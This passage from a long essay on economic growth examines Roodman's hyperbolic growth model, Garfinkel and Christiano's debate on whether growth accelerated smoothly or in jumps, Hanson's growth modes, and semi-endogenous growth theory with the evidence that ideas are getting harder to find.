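Roodman also fitted the model to population. The estimate of B is 0.56, almost the same as for output, and the median explosion year is 2175, with a standard error of 48 years. This date is later than the one for output because birth rates have fallen. It implies population growth of about 1.15% in 2019, close to the actual 1.1%.

The fitted equation matches actual population growth around 2019 only because the two curves happened to cross then. The equation gives growth of about 0.8% for 1968, when the actual rate peaked at 2.1%, and its curve rises through the decades in which actual growth was falling. Growth has slowed further since 2019, while the equation has it still rising. Population had already diverged from the 1960 doomsday formula, and according to *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025), demographers marginalized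 that formula once the gap became clear from the late 1970s.

This estimate of B is also about half of the 1.03 that Kremer obtained from his full series, which ends in 1990. His figure was close to 1, the value that the simple theory of the ideas feedback loop predicts. With about three more decades of falling birth rates and a different method, the estimate no longer matches the theory.

The fits to output per person fail badly. For the world, B is 1.7, and the median simulated history that starts in 10,000 BCE explodes in about 6800 BCE. For France, B is 0.95, and the median history explodes in about 6700 BCE. Roodman used France to represent the frontier because its records are good from 1280 onwards and it was close to the frontier in both Roman and modern times.

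Average income barely changed for thousands of years, then took off within two or three centuries. An equation in which growth depends only on the level of income can reproduce such a sudden rise only if B is large. But with a large B, a run of good luck at any time in the ancient world would have been enough to set off the explosion, and over thousands of years such a run becomes likely. According to Malthus's theory, population growth used up each gain in income, which a model with a single variable cannot represent.

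The dates the model gives for the future are no better. Starting from 2019, the median explosion year for world output per person is 2028, which implies growth of about 6.5% in 2019, compared with an actual 1.8%. For France, it is 2065. Roodman himself says the model suits output better than output per person, since income per person isn't something people can invest. The failure still matters to the mid-century question, because this kind of model can't describe output per person at the frontier, the steadiest part of the growth record.

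### What other curves give

AI Impacts reached a similar result with a simpler method. Using De Long's series, it found that each doubling of the world economy multiplied the yearly increase in output by 2^1.5 to 2^1.75, or about 2.8 to 3.4 times. In the notation used here, B is between 0.5 and 0.75, which includes Roodman's preferred 0.55. If B is 0.5, an economy on this path that is currently growing by 1% a year would reach infinite output in about 200 years.

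AI Impacts then calculated when a forecaster would have expected the growth explosion by extrapolating from different periods of history. Growth from the years 0 to 500 pointed to a date between 1700 and 2000, growth from 500 to 1000 to around 2100, and growth from 1300 to 1950 to the later part of the twentieth century. By the last estimate, the explosion should already have happened. AI Impacts writes that growth "has fallen substantially behind this trend" over the course of the twentieth century.

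This places the start of the shortfall earlier than the 1980s because the two estimates use different curves. AI Impacts compares recent growth with a path that would have reached infinity before 2000, so growth had to reach very high rates by the 1960s to keep up. Roodman's path reaches infinity in 2047 because it was fitted partly to the slow decades after 1960.

A curve with B = 1 gives an even earlier departure. *Mathematical Analysis of Anthropogenic Signatures* (2018) fits such a curve to Maddison's figures. The fitted curve reaches infinity in about 1979, a few years later than in Nielsen's similar fit. Growth on this curve would have been about 5% in 1960 and 11% in 1970, while actual growth was 5.0% in the 1960s and 3.8% in the 1970s. According to the paper, the departure began around 1950 and there was no "Great Acceleration", environmental scientists' name for the surge in human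 activity after the war.

That denial is misleading. Growth in the same data rose from 0.6% a year in the 1940s to 4.7% in the 1950s, which is an acceleration in the ordinary sense. The curve was about to rise even faster. Choosing a different curve therefore moves the departure from the 1950s to the 1980s. None of the curves matches growth since 1990.

### What Roodman concludes from the misfit

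Roodman concludes that the model captures the broad acceleration and some of the randomness around it but "leaves much out". He does not think the misfit refutes it. The industrial revolution was faster than the model predicts, and recent growth has been slower and steadier. He thinks richer theories, with separate roles for population, education and technology, explain both better.

Roodman also gives reasons not to discard the acceleration altogether. One is that a single equation roughly fits 12,000 years, and declaring a complete break with the past adds an assumption that the evidence may not require. Another is that economists lack an equally simple theory of steady growth. Robert Solow and Trevor Swan, who developed the standard model in the 1950s, got steady growth by assuming that technology improves at a constant rate. Roodman considers population growth the most plausible natural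 source of a constant rate, but notes that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s, while income per person grew steadily.

He doesn't reject accelerating models for predicting infinite output either. He simulated an economy in which production uses up natural resources that slowly renew themselves. The growing stock of resources brings the explosion forward by about a thousand years. Then rapid growth exhausts them, and output falls to zero. Output in the simulation still tends to accelerate, but it never becomes infinite. He hopes the simulation is unrealistic, partly because the people in it never change their behaviour as resources run out.

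He still thinks that forecasts of 2.5% a year or less underestimate how unstable the world economy is. The rankings give that view only limited support. They show that a simple accelerating model predicts growth that is too slow for the nineteenth century and too fast for the decades since 1990. Large departures from trend are some evidence of instability, but recent growth has also varied less than the model allows, which is unexpected in an unstable system.

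## Whether growth accelerated smoothly or in jumps

Roodman models the last 12,000 years as a single process in which growth speeds up because the economy gets bigger. Under that model, fifty years of growth at 3 to 4% is an interruption that needs explaining. Many economic historians instead describe a few long periods of slow growth separated by rare and fairly quick transitions. If they are right, there was never a smooth acceleration to interrupt, and the growth rate since 1950 just reflects the latest of several regimes.

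The AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel has argued against the view that growth accelerated smoothly, but in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) he accepts that the growth rate of world output rose over the centuries around the industrial revolution and "most likely stabilized around the middle of the 20th century". The dispute is mostly about the thousands of years before the industrial revolution, for which the data are some of the least reliable in economics.

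### Where the figures before 1820 come from

In Roodman's preferred series for world output, at most five of the 24 entries before 1800 use an income estimate from Maddison. Roodman assumed or interpolated the income figures for the rest.

De Long estimated early incomes from population growth. In the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries, each extra percentage point of population growth was associated with about $1,165 more income per person, and he applied that relationship to the distant past. His estimates of income per person rise from $404 to $494 between the years 1 and 1000, while Maddison's later estimates fall from $467 to $453. Roodman doubts that a relationship from a period when incomes were rising above subsistence can describe a period when they were stuck at that level.

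These disagreements about income don't much affect the shape of the curve, because population rose more than a hundredfold between 10,000 BCE and 1600, while income rose by less than half. Whether early growth accelerated therefore depends almost entirely on how population grew.

Most of the population figures come from one book, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). Kremer and Roodman both used it for dates back to 10,000 BCE, and Maddison relied on it heavily for dates before 1500. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane examined how McEvedy and Jones arrived at their numbers. They acknowledged that some were guesses, writing that "we haven't just pulled the figures out of the sky. Well, not often."

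Guinnane (2021), in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World*, found that McEvedy and Jones often chose a round percentage for growth and worked out the population from that for their *Atlas of World Population History*. For 35% of countries, they used the same growth rate between the years 1 and 1000. They gave Afghanistan half of Iran's population at every date before 1900, and Kenya and Uganda identical populations until 1800. The quantitative record for Burma consists of a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, but the book gives figures back to 400 BCE. For other places, they guessed how many people a certain kind of economy could feed.

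Guinnane is mainly criticising economists who use the figures country by country. A world total should be more reliable because independent errors tend to cancel, but errors copied from one country to the next don't. Other estimates of world population rarely differ by more than 30%, but this is little reassurance, because researchers have borrowed from one another and McEvedy and Jones partly aimed to agree with earlier totals.

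The population in the year 1 matters most, because it divides early history into two long periods whose growth rates we can compare. McEvedy and Jones put it 100 million below their figure for the year 1000, partly because that "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" they thought everyone accepted. Kremer's table has 170 million people in the year 1, and his growth rates imply about 545 million in 1600. The table below varies the year 1 figure and keeps those for 10,000 BCE (4 million) and 1600 fixed. The lowest and highest rows are the ends of the ±75% error range that Roodman uses for the year 1.

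| Population in the year 1 (millions) | Growth, 10,000 BCE to year 1 (% a year) | Growth, year 1 to 1600 (% a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | 0.024 | 0.160 |
| 170 | 0.037 | 0.073 |
| 255 | 0.042 | 0.047 |
| 298 | 0.043 | 0.038 |

Using the standard estimate of world population in the year 1, growth doubled after that date. If the population was 50% larger, the acceleration nearly disappears, and at the top of the range of estimates, growth slowed slightly. At the bottom of the range, growth rose almost sevenfold. The main evidence for acceleration between the spread of farming and the industrial revolution therefore depends on this one estimate, which was chosen partly for how well it fitted a curve.

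### Garfinkel's case for a one-off transition

Garfinkel tested what he calls the hyperbolic growth hypothesis, the claim that growth rose in proportion to the size of the economy from at least the start of farming until the twentieth century. He fitted the accelerating equation to population figures from 10,000 BCE onwards, adding one observation at a time. If growth had been hyperbolic all along, the scale effect B should be clearly above 0 well before the industrial revolution, but it was not significantly above 0 until about 1750. With data up to 1700, the confidence interval ran from about −0.2 to 0.5. That range includes steady exponential growth (B = 0), while Roodman's estimate for population, 0.56, lies just outside it.

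If longer intervals are weighted more heavily, which is reasonable because the data points are so unevenly spaced, B is significantly above 0 for most of the period, though still below 1. But this result comes mostly from one observation, for 10,000 to 5000 BCE, around the first move to farming. Without it, B is again indistinguishable from 0 until roughly the industrial revolution.

Garfinkel puts little weight on any of these results because he thinks many of the numbers are close to armchair guesses. As far as he could tell, Kremer's figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE all come from one speculative paragraph in an older book. Garfinkel's own result may also be circular. Guinnane says that McEvedy and Jones believed population grew at a constant rate until the late Middle Ages. A regression on their figures that finds steady growth may only be recovering that assumption.

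He makes a stronger point about Kremer's full series. The same regression would give a B above 0 even if there had been no growth before 1700 and a steady 2% afterwards, because it needs only one large and lasting rise in the growth rate. So we can't determine whether the industrial revolution continued an old trend or broke with it from an estimate of B that includes that revolution, or from a good visual fit to 12,000 years of data.

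Garfinkel also looked at newer archaeological estimates of regional population, which researchers make by counting the human remains, charcoal and other deposits radiocarbon-dated to each period and correcting for decay. Most of these series have a sharp burst of growth, which researchers often link to the start of intensive farming, and many are flat or falling afterwards. That looks more like a jump than a gradual acceleration. But changes in how people live also affect what they leave behind, and Garfinkel gave about a one-in-three chance that the series are almost uninformative on this question.

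His sympathy for jumps comes more from economic history than from any of these series. Britain produced a very large share of the important inventions of the industrial revolution, although China had perhaps thirty times as many people and a similar level of development. If growth came mainly from the number of potential inventors, it is odd that it took off in Britain. Population also can't explain why South Korea has grown perhaps ten times as fast as North Korea for much of their history. Bad institutions can evidently hold growth down for decades, and growth may surge when they change. Perhaps every country before 1800 faced such barriers.

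One plausible barrier was energy. Before people used fossil fuels on a large scale, nearly all the energy for making and moving things came from plants, which people ate, fed to animals or burned. Waterwheels and windmills helped, but people had to use their power on site. Much of China's growth between 200 and 1800 came from new crops, newly cleared land and better markets, and Garfinkel thinks better machines and techniques contributed much less. Growth of that kind can go on for a long time, but it is harder to see why it would keep accelerating.

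### The replies from Roodman and Christiano

Roodman objected that Garfinkel had tested the wrong hypothesis. Much of the paper is about whether B is 1, but any B above 0 also leads to a singularity date, and Roodman's estimate is 0.55. Showing that B is below 1 would refute Kremer's version of the theory but would be little evidence against a singularity. Garfinkel agreed that B above 0 is the more important hypothesis. He had started with B = 1 and only partly revised the paper.

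Roodman also objected that if a researcher models output as a curve plus an error term without saying how the errors behave, any curve fits, because the error term can absorb whatever the curve gets wrong. If a model has population levelling off in 1950, for example, all its errors after that date will be positive, and a test for patterns in the errors will detect the misfit. Without such a test, a statement that growth was "roughly" proportional to output can't be false. Roodman thought Garfinkel's criticism of Kremer ignored this, because Kremer had checked his errors.

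This is a good standard, but Roodman's model doesn't fully meet it either, because its errors since 1820 follow a clear pattern. Roodman accepts that growth may come in episodes, and even that the episodes may all be in the past. But he thinks the episodes still lack a simple theory, meaning an equation in which the present state of the economy determines when the next one comes.

Garfinkel objected that explaining growth by population leaves out institutions, culture and energy, which historians usually write about. Roodman answered that economists' "technology" already includes anything that lets a society get more from the same inputs. A larger population may also mean more societies trying different arrangements and copying the ones that work. This defense makes the theory harder to dismiss but also harder to test, because almost any cause of growth can then count as technology.

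Garfinkel was partly responding to a blog post on hyperbolic growth by Christiano, who agreed that the population figures for 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use. Christiano thought this removed one piece of evidence for continuous acceleration and should leave everyone more uncertain, but he didn't see why uncertainty should favour jumps. A model with three separate growth rates needs more parameters than one smooth curve, so it ought to fit better even if it is wrong. After 1500, where the data are better, three steady rates fit terribly because the growth rate kept rising for centuries.

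He also offered a simple check on whether growth was steady between the start of farming and the industrial revolution. If population grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years, it would have risen over those years by a factor of:

5^(10,000/1,700) ≈ 13,000

The standard figures put the actual rise at about 43-fold. No plausible error in the ancient data could explain a gap that large, so growth must have sped up. But if population only doubled between the years 1 and 1500, the same calculation gives a factor of about 100, which is much easier to reconcile with the 43-fold rise. Christiano's check therefore depends on the same doubtful figure for the year 1.

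They disagreed most about China. Christiano argued that China's population was also growing at an unprecedented rate by the eighteenth century, and that it would probably have industrialised within a few centuries of Europe. In a model whose random shocks can shift events by 500 years, chance is enough to explain why Britain industrialised first. Garfinkel replied that China's population surge came largely from American crops such as maize and potatoes, which grew on land unsuitable for rice or wheat. By one estimate he cited, China's industrial sector halved as a share of the economy between 1600 and 1840, and income per person fell by about a quarter. He said most historians don't think China was close to an industrial revolution.

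Garfinkel seems right that China was not about to industrialise in 1800. But this is weaker evidence against a smooth trend than it looks, because a theory about the whole world over thousands of years doesn't predict which country will industrialise first, or in which century. For the same reason, the timing of the industrial revolution is only weak evidence for such a theory.

Some of the disagreement may be about scale. The economic historian Anton Howes pointed out in the same discussion that every invention has a limited effect, since farmers eventually run out of fields to use a tractor on. Steady growth is then a long series of gains that each fade. A gain adds more to total output when it affects a larger industry, so a great improvement in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have shown up in an economy that was mostly farming. Progress could therefore have been fairly continuous while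 measured growth jumped, or the reverse.

*Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017) argues that economists are mistaken to divide history into regimes, because the growth rate of a hyperbola rises continuously, without any sudden change. That is true of a hyperbola, but a smooth curve fitted to the data will be smooth even if growth actually came in jumps, so the argument assumes the smoothness it needs to show.

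### Hanson's growth modes

The economist Robin Hanson quantified the view that growth accelerated in jumps. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised until the end of 2000) models world output over two million years as a combination of economies that each grow at a constant rate. A fast-growing economy can remain a tiny part of the total for a long time. When it becomes the largest part, the growth rate of the whole rises to match its own.

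In the simplest version, Hanson added the economies together. Three of them, which he called hunting, farming and industry, gave a visibly poor fit, because the industrial revolution was too gradual. He had to add a fourth, with a doubling time of 58 years, which he could not connect to any real change in how people lived. He therefore tried another way of combining them, the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) formula, which lets the speed of the transition vary:

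combined output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

Here x and y are the sizes of the old and new economies. When a is 1, the two sizes add. A larger a makes the transition more sudden. The growth rate of the whole is the average of the two economies' growth rates, weighted by x^a and y^a. If a is close to 0, these weights change very little even when one economy becomes many times larger than the other, so a transition can last for centuries. Hanson estimated a at 2.4 for the change from hunting to farming and 0.094 for the change to industry.

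| Mode | Doubling time, simple sum | Largest from | Doubling time, CES | Largest from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE | 224,000 years | 2,000,000 BCE |
| Farming | 860 years | 4700 BCE | 909 years | 4856 BCE |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | none | none |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 6.3 years | 2020 |

Both versions have an average error of less than 2%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola Hanson could fit, which reached infinity in 2004. But one would expect a better fit, because each version has eight adjustable parameters, against four in Roodman's model, and Hanson was fitting only 54 data points.

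The evidence for the hunting mode is especially weak. Hanson took his population figure for 750,000 BCE, half a million people, from the anthropologist Kenneth Weiss. Roodman found that Weiss's own assumptions, 0.28 people per square kilometre over 34.5 million square kilometres, give 9.65 million, and Weiss quickly accepted that the paper probably contained an error. The corrected figure is more than twice the number of people alive in 10,000 BCE, so if it is right, the population did not grow steadily under hunting. Hanson's starting figure of about 10,000 people comes from genetic evidence, which indicates the size of the breeding population that modern people descend from. The total number of people alive could have been much larger.

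Roodman also thinks the model lacks a theory. Taken literally, it implies that every economic revolution was already under way two million years ago but was too small to notice. Extrapolating the industrial economy back to the year 1, with a doubling time of 15 years, gives a value far below a trillion-trillionth of a dollar. Hanson avoids this implication by suggesting that a new growth mode may become possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, density or level of technology. But his equations don't include such a threshold, so they can't be used to predict when the economy will reach the next one.

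### How Hanson's industrial mode compares with growth since 1950

Hanson's two versions imply different growth paths after 1950. In the simple sum, industry had nearly taken over by then, so growth should have been almost constant. In the CES version, which Hanson preferred, the world was only halfway through the transition in 2020 and growth should still be rising.

The table below gives the approximate growth rates that Hanson's parameters imply at the middle of each period. He used De Long's series with the adjustment for new goods, so the last column adds 0.7 percentage points to the measured rates, including those since 2000.

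| Period | Simple sum (% a year) | CES (% a year) | Actual, with adjustment (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1900–1950 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| 1950–1970 | 4.2 | 4.0 | 5.6 |
| 1970–2000 | 4.5 | 4.7 | 3.9 |
| 2000–2025 | 4.6 | 5.5 | 4.1 |

The simple sum does fairly well. It misses the postwar boom and overestimates growth since 1970 by about half a percentage point, but it correctly predicted little change in growth. Its 15-year doubling time is close to that of the postwar boom, but since 1970 output has taken about 20 years to double, or 17 to 18 with the adjustment for new goods.

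The CES version does worse. World output has never doubled in anything close to the model's 6.3 years, and growth has been lower since 1970 than during the postwar boom, whereas the model has it rising by 1.5 percentage points. The model's error is smaller than that of the hyperbolic curves but similar in kind, because a transition that lasts for centuries looks much like a smooth acceleration. So a jump makes steady growth unsurprising only if it was over by about 1950.

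If growth came in jumps, it would not be strange for the acceleration to have ended. On Hanson's figures, output doubled about nine times under hunting and seven or eight times under farming. It has doubled about four times since 1950. Garfinkel's version, in which a barrier to growth disappeared between roughly 1600 and 1950, also leads us to expect a long stretch at the new rate afterwards. It doesn't explain why growth was higher in the 1960s than since, but catch-up by Europe and Japan can account for much of that.

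*Additive Growth* (Philippon, 2023) found that total factor productivity, which is output per unit of labour and capital combined, rises by a constant amount each year, not by a constant percentage. It also found that this yearly increase became larger only around 1650, 1830 and 1930. Between those dates, the percentage growth rate should gradually fall. Growth in American output per person has fallen since the 1950s, from 2.5% a year to 1.2%, although Philippon measured total factor productivity instead.

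### Whether there could be another jump

Hanson studied past transitions to learn about the next one. In the CES version, each mode doubled roughly 150 to 240 times as fast as the one before it. Dividing the latest mode's doubling time of 6.3 years by these factors gives a new doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. At 2.1 weeks, output would grow nearly 30 million-fold in a year. In the December 2000 version, Hanson describes the new doubling time as "measured in days, not years" and writes that the evidence only "weakly suggests" such a mode might appear within a century.

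In the simple sum, the industrial mode is only about four times as fast as the unnamed one before it, so the next doubling time could be anywhere from 0.05 to four years. Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), a message sent to a mailing list that June, had put the next doubling time between one month and four years. The central estimate moved a long way in two years, mostly because Hanson changed how the modes combine.

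The timing is just as uncertain. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings as an earlier one did, it would end in 1963, 2032 or 2066 by the simple sum. By the CES version it would end in 1976 or 1996, and both years have passed without a new mode. The two-week estimate, which Hanson called "remarkably precise", is precise only because three ratios happen to be similar. One of them compares the growth of the human population with the growth of animal brains over 550 million years, and Hanson noted that brain size doesn't translate directly into output. Without that ratio, two past transitions remain, and the doubtful Stone Age population figures affect one of them.

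Even so, the jump view is a weaker argument against explosive growth than it may seem. Roodman pointed out that if Hanson's reasoning holds for the next mode, it should hold for the one after. If each mode lasts eight doublings and is 150 times as fast as the last, a mode that doubles every two weeks would last 16 weeks. The next would double in a little over two hours and last about 18 hours, and the one after that would last seven minutes. Output would reach infinity about four months after the first jump, even though growth within each mode was exponential.

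Two or three events may be too few to extrapolate that far from. A more modest approach is to ask how often jumps happen. Philippon suggested that breaks might be random, with a chance of about 0.5% to 1% in any year. At those odds, the chance of no break in the 96 years since 1930 is between 38% and 62%, so a quiet period that long would not be unusual. The chance of at least one break by 2100 is between 31% and 52%. The Roots of Progress, a blog on the history of technology, argues that random breaks are an unsatisfying explanation, since growth has sped up over the long run and a constant chance doesn't explain why. A constant chance also doesn't determine how large a break would be, and Philippon's past breaks raised growth by far less than Hanson's jumps.

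Garfinkel thinks that someone who knew only that the growth rate had jumped twice should put the chance of at least one more jump above 50%. That is lower than a hyperbolic curve would suggest, but he doesn't consider it low. Christiano disagrees with him more about past growth than about what to expect. Based on the historical record, Christiano's view of a new acceleration is "maybe, maybe not", and he says it would be the same if Garfinkel were right about everything.

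Unlike Hanson and Roodman, they give no date. If growth accelerated smoothly, we can estimate from the size of the economy roughly when the explosion should happen, and the decades since 1970 count against the theory because the explosion is late. If growth jumps, we had no reason to expect a jump in any particular decade, and the steady growth since 1970 is weak evidence either way. There may also be no more jumps. A reader of Garfinkel's paper suggested that the number of transformative inventions is finite and that people made most of them in the last 200 years. In that case, the industrial revolution was the steep part of an S-shaped curve, and growth will eventually fall towards zero.

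## Why the acceleration stopped

The leading explanation is that extra output stopped leading to extra people, which broke the ideas feedback loop. The cause was the demographic transition, the fall in birth rates that follows rising income and falling mortality. Davidson dates the transition to about 1880 in the frontier countries, around the time growth there became steady.

The rest of the world followed much later. According to United Nations figures that Roodman cites, women had 4.97 children on average in 1950–55 and 2.47 in 2015–20. Death rates fell before birth rates did, so world population growth kept rising until 1968.

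The link between output and population had weakened long before that. While Malthus's theory held, population grew about as fast as output. In the world figures given earlier, population growth was about three-quarters of output growth between 1800 and 1850, and between about a third and a half in every period since. Much of the world's growth was therefore raising incomes a century before the growth rate stopped rising.

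This delay is consistent with the explanation, because children take decades to become inventors, and because catch-up by poorer countries and falling death rates kept raising world growth after growth at the frontier had settled. But the explanation can't account for the sudden drop in output growth in the early 1970s. Population growth hardly changed between the 1960s and the 1970s, while output growth fell by 1.4 percentage points, mostly because catch-up slowed.

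The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander gave the popular version of this explanation in a 2019 essay, which argued that the singularity was cancelled in about 1960. He wrote that the industrial revolution used machines to make up for missing people, but "tractors can't invent things", so money no longer reliably produced researchers. Some of his details are wrong and one reader objected to his chart, but neither problem affects the mechanism. He says that population left the doomsday curve in 1961 and that growth has been a constant 2% since then. Population actually stayed above the curve until the 1990s, and 2% is the American rate per person. The chart spaces dates by how long before 2020 they fall, and measuring from 2050 or 2100 instead bunches the latest points together and makes the break look much milder.

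### Why growth settled instead of stopping

Breaking the loop explains why growth stopped speeding up, but not why it carried on at a steady rate. The best-known answer is semi-endogenous growth theory, in which lasting growth per person depends on growth in the number of researchers. Jones (2021), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, sets out a version that starts with the production of ideas:

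new ideas per year = R^λ · A^φ

R is the number of researchers and A is the level of technology, or the stock of ideas. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If it is 1, twice as many researchers have twice as many ideas, and if it is lower, some of them repeat each other's discoveries. The exponent φ measures how existing ideas affect the search for new ones. A positive φ means that past discoveries help, and a negative φ means that they have used up the easy finds. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate:

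growth rate of technology = R^λ / A^(1−φ)

The rate is constant only if the top and bottom of this fraction grow equally fast. If the number of researchers grows at a rate n, the top grows at λn, and the bottom grows at (1−φ) times the growth rate of technology. Setting the two equal gives:

growth rate of technology = λn / (1−φ)

Suppose λ is 1, φ is −2 and the number of researchers grows by 3% a year. Technology then grows by 3% / 3 = 1% a year. In the simplest version of the model, output per person grows at the same rate.

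An economy growing at a different rate drifts towards that rate. If technology is growing by 2% a year, the bottom of the fraction grows by 6% and the top by only 3%, so the growth rate falls by about 3% of its value in a year, from 2% to 1.94%. If technology is growing by 0.5%, the top grows faster than the bottom and the growth rate rises. Jones calculates that an economy would take about 14 years to get halfway from 2% to 1% if φ = −2, and about 200 years if φ = 0.8.

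Before the demographic transition, n was not fixed. Faster technological progress raised output, which raised population growth and eventually the growth in the number of people having ideas. The steady growth rate therefore rose as the economy approached it. Once parents stopped having more children when their incomes rose, the steady rate stayed fixed and growth could settle.

Growth would have hit a limit even if birth rates had stayed high, because people can have children only so fast. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) shows that in a semi-endogenous model, a ceiling on population growth also limits output growth to a rate of similar size. If population could grow by at most 4% a year, for example, then using the numbers above, output could grow by at most 1.3% a year per person and 5.3% in total. This ceiling did not stop the acceleration, since world population has never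 grown by more than 2.1% a year. But it means that human births could not have supported growth of 30% a year for long.

### Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

The theory requires φ to be below 1, which means that a fixed number of researchers produces slower and slower percentage growth. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tests this by dividing the growth rate of technology by the number of researchers, a ratio called research productivity. For the United States as a whole, the paper uses total factor productivity as the measure of technology. It calculates the number of researchers as how many people the spending on research, software and creative work could have hired at the average earnings of men with at least four years of college.

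Research effort rose 23-fold after the 1930s, while productivity growth was stable or falling. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 41, or about 5% a year. The Register's *Boffins fear we might be running out of ideas* (2017) reported that, at that pace, research effort has to double every 13 years to keep growth constant.

Bloom and colleagues found that Moore's law, the doubling of the number of transistors on a chip about every two years, now takes more than 18 times as many researchers to sustain as it did in the early 1970s. They also found that research productivity fell by about 5% a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for treatments of cancer and heart disease. Among listed firms it fell by around 10% a year on average, though the data there are worse.

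Research productivity can fall fast even if φ is not very low. Chip density grew by 35% a year while research effort on chips grew by about 7%. If λ is 1, then 1−φ is the growth rate of effort divided by that of density, or about 0.2. Chip research became so much less productive mainly because chips improved so much. For the whole American economy, where effort grew by a little over 4% a year and technology by well under 2%, Jones puts 1−φ at about 3. The estimates for corn and soybeans are 6 or 7.

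Measured research productivity falls by definition when growth is steady and recorded effort rises, so the result depends on counting effort properly. Jones suspects that the statistics undercount research, since they mostly leave out the work of starting new firms. If they missed a larger share of research in the 1930s than they do now, effort has risen less than 23-fold. But φ could be 1 only if effort had stayed roughly level for eighty years, and an error that large is hard to imagine.

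Researchers may also have become less productive for reasons unrelated to the supply of ideas. The entrepreneur Patrick Collison blames red tape and changes in culture, and some economists think that inventors now spend more effort protecting their profits. Either cause would produce much the same data as a dwindling supply of ideas, but if one of them is responsible, better institutions could restore faster growth.

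### Slower population growth in the United States

American history seems at first to contradict the theory. American population growth fell fourfold between the 1820s and the 2010s. If researchers had been a fixed share of the population, growth per person should eventually have fallen just as far, but it showed no lasting fall before the mid-2000s.

Part of the reply is that the United States is the wrong unit of analysis, because ideas cross borders and American growth depends on researchers in every country that produces new ideas. Jones makes the same point about Luxembourg and Singapore, whose growth obviously doesn't depend only on their own inventions.

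The larger part of the explanation is that the number of researchers grew much faster than the population. Fernald and Jones (2014), in *The Future of U.S. Economic Growth*, divided American growth between 1950 and 2007 into its sources. Technology grew by 1.61% a year and research effort by 4.2%. The ratio of the two, 0.38, is their estimate of λ/(1−φ). Population growth of a little over 1% a year would by itself have produced only 0.4 points of technology growth. The rest came from a rising share of workers doing research. Jones later made a rougher estimate that also allows for women and Black Americans moving into jobs that discrimination had closed to them.

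| Source of growth (percentage points a year) | Fernald and Jones, output per hour | Jones, output per person |
|---|---|---|
| Capital relative to output | 0 | 0 |
| Education and skills | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Share of people in work | not counted | 0.2 |
| Better use of people's talents | not separated | 0.3 |
| Share of workers in research | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Population growth | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Total | 2.0 | 2.0 |

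Both estimates attribute only about a fifth of American growth to population growth, the only source in the theory that can last. Schooling rose from about 7 years for Americans born in the 1880s to almost 14 for those born in the 1970s, but it has since stopped rising. The share of workers in research must also level off eventually.

This accounting is consistent with the theory but does little to test it. Jones admits that he has one known quantity, the contribution of ideas to growth, and two unknown ones, so he simply set λ/(1−φ) to one third. The accounting also starts in 1950, while American population growth had been falling since the 1820s. For the theory to explain the whole record, schooling and research would have had to rise just fast enough to offset slower population growth for well over a century, and nothing in the theory makes that happen. Jones (2023), in *The Outlook for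 Long-Term Economic Growth*, calls the stability of American growth surprising.

A better test is whether economic growth slows when research employment grows more slowly. Research employment in the United States grew by 3.4% a year between 1981 and 2003 and by 2.1% between 2003 and 2018, a drop of 38%. American growth per person has averaged 1.2% a year since 2007, which is 40% below the earlier 2%. The similarity of the two drops is encouraging, though the financial crisis and the pandemic also held growth down. The similarity also depends on which countries' researchers are counted. Across the rich countries, China and Russia together, growth in research employment slowed only from 3.2% to 3.0%, so we would expect almost no slowdown in economic growth.

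### The knife-edge problem

Economists have long wanted a theory that produces steady growth without assuming it. In the economist Paul Romer's 1990 model, φ is exactly 1, so a constant number of researchers produces constant growth forever. If φ is any higher, growth speeds up until output is infinite, and if it is any lower, growth fades. Davidson found that most models of this kind need a knife-edge condition, meaning that some parameter must have one exact value, usually with no good reason to expect it. In 2007 the economist Jakub Growiec proved that a wide class of growth models can't avoid such a condition.

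Growth can look constant over a century or two even if φ is not exactly 1. Suppose the number of researchers is constant and growth starts at 2%. After 150 years, growth would be about 2.4% with φ at 1.05 and about 1.7% with φ at 0.95. Nobody could confidently distinguish either path from constant 2% growth in the American data. Romer's model fails instead because research effort has multiplied without a similar increase in growth.

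Semi-endogenous theory works with any φ below 1, but it requires the number of researchers to grow at a constant percentage rate. Jones defends this by comparing people with dividing cells. Each generation has children in proportion to its size, so population, unlike ideas and machines, naturally changes by a percentage. That is a good reason to describe population growth as a percentage, but not to expect the percentage to stay constant, and it has changed over time.

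Better-educated researchers can't easily take the place of more researchers either. For that to work, schooling would have to keep multiplying people's abilities, so that a child whose parents had twice as much skill learned twice as much in each hour of class. Jones sees essentially no evidence that this happens. More schooling raises the level of output, but it stops adding to growth once schooling stops increasing.

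Roodman reached the knife edge from the other direction, using a model in which technology, capital, population and skills each receive a share of output, while natural resources are fixed. In his illustrative numbers, a 1% rise in each of capital, population and skills raises output by 0.9%.

If capital, population and skills each receive a steady share of output, they can grow at a constant rate only by growing as fast as output does. Call that rate g. Output then grows by the growth of technology plus 0.9g, which means:

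growth rate of technology = 0.1 × g

Technology also receives a share of output, and its growth is steady only if output grows (1−φ) times as fast:

g = (1−φ) × growth rate of technology

Both equations hold at a positive growth rate only if φ is exactly −9. At any other value the only steady growth rate is zero, and when φ is above −9 that rate is unstable. Roodman simulated two such economies that were identical except for their starting stocks of technology, capital and skills, which were 0.03117 in one and 0.03107 in the other. The first exploded around 1800 and the second fell into a poverty trap.

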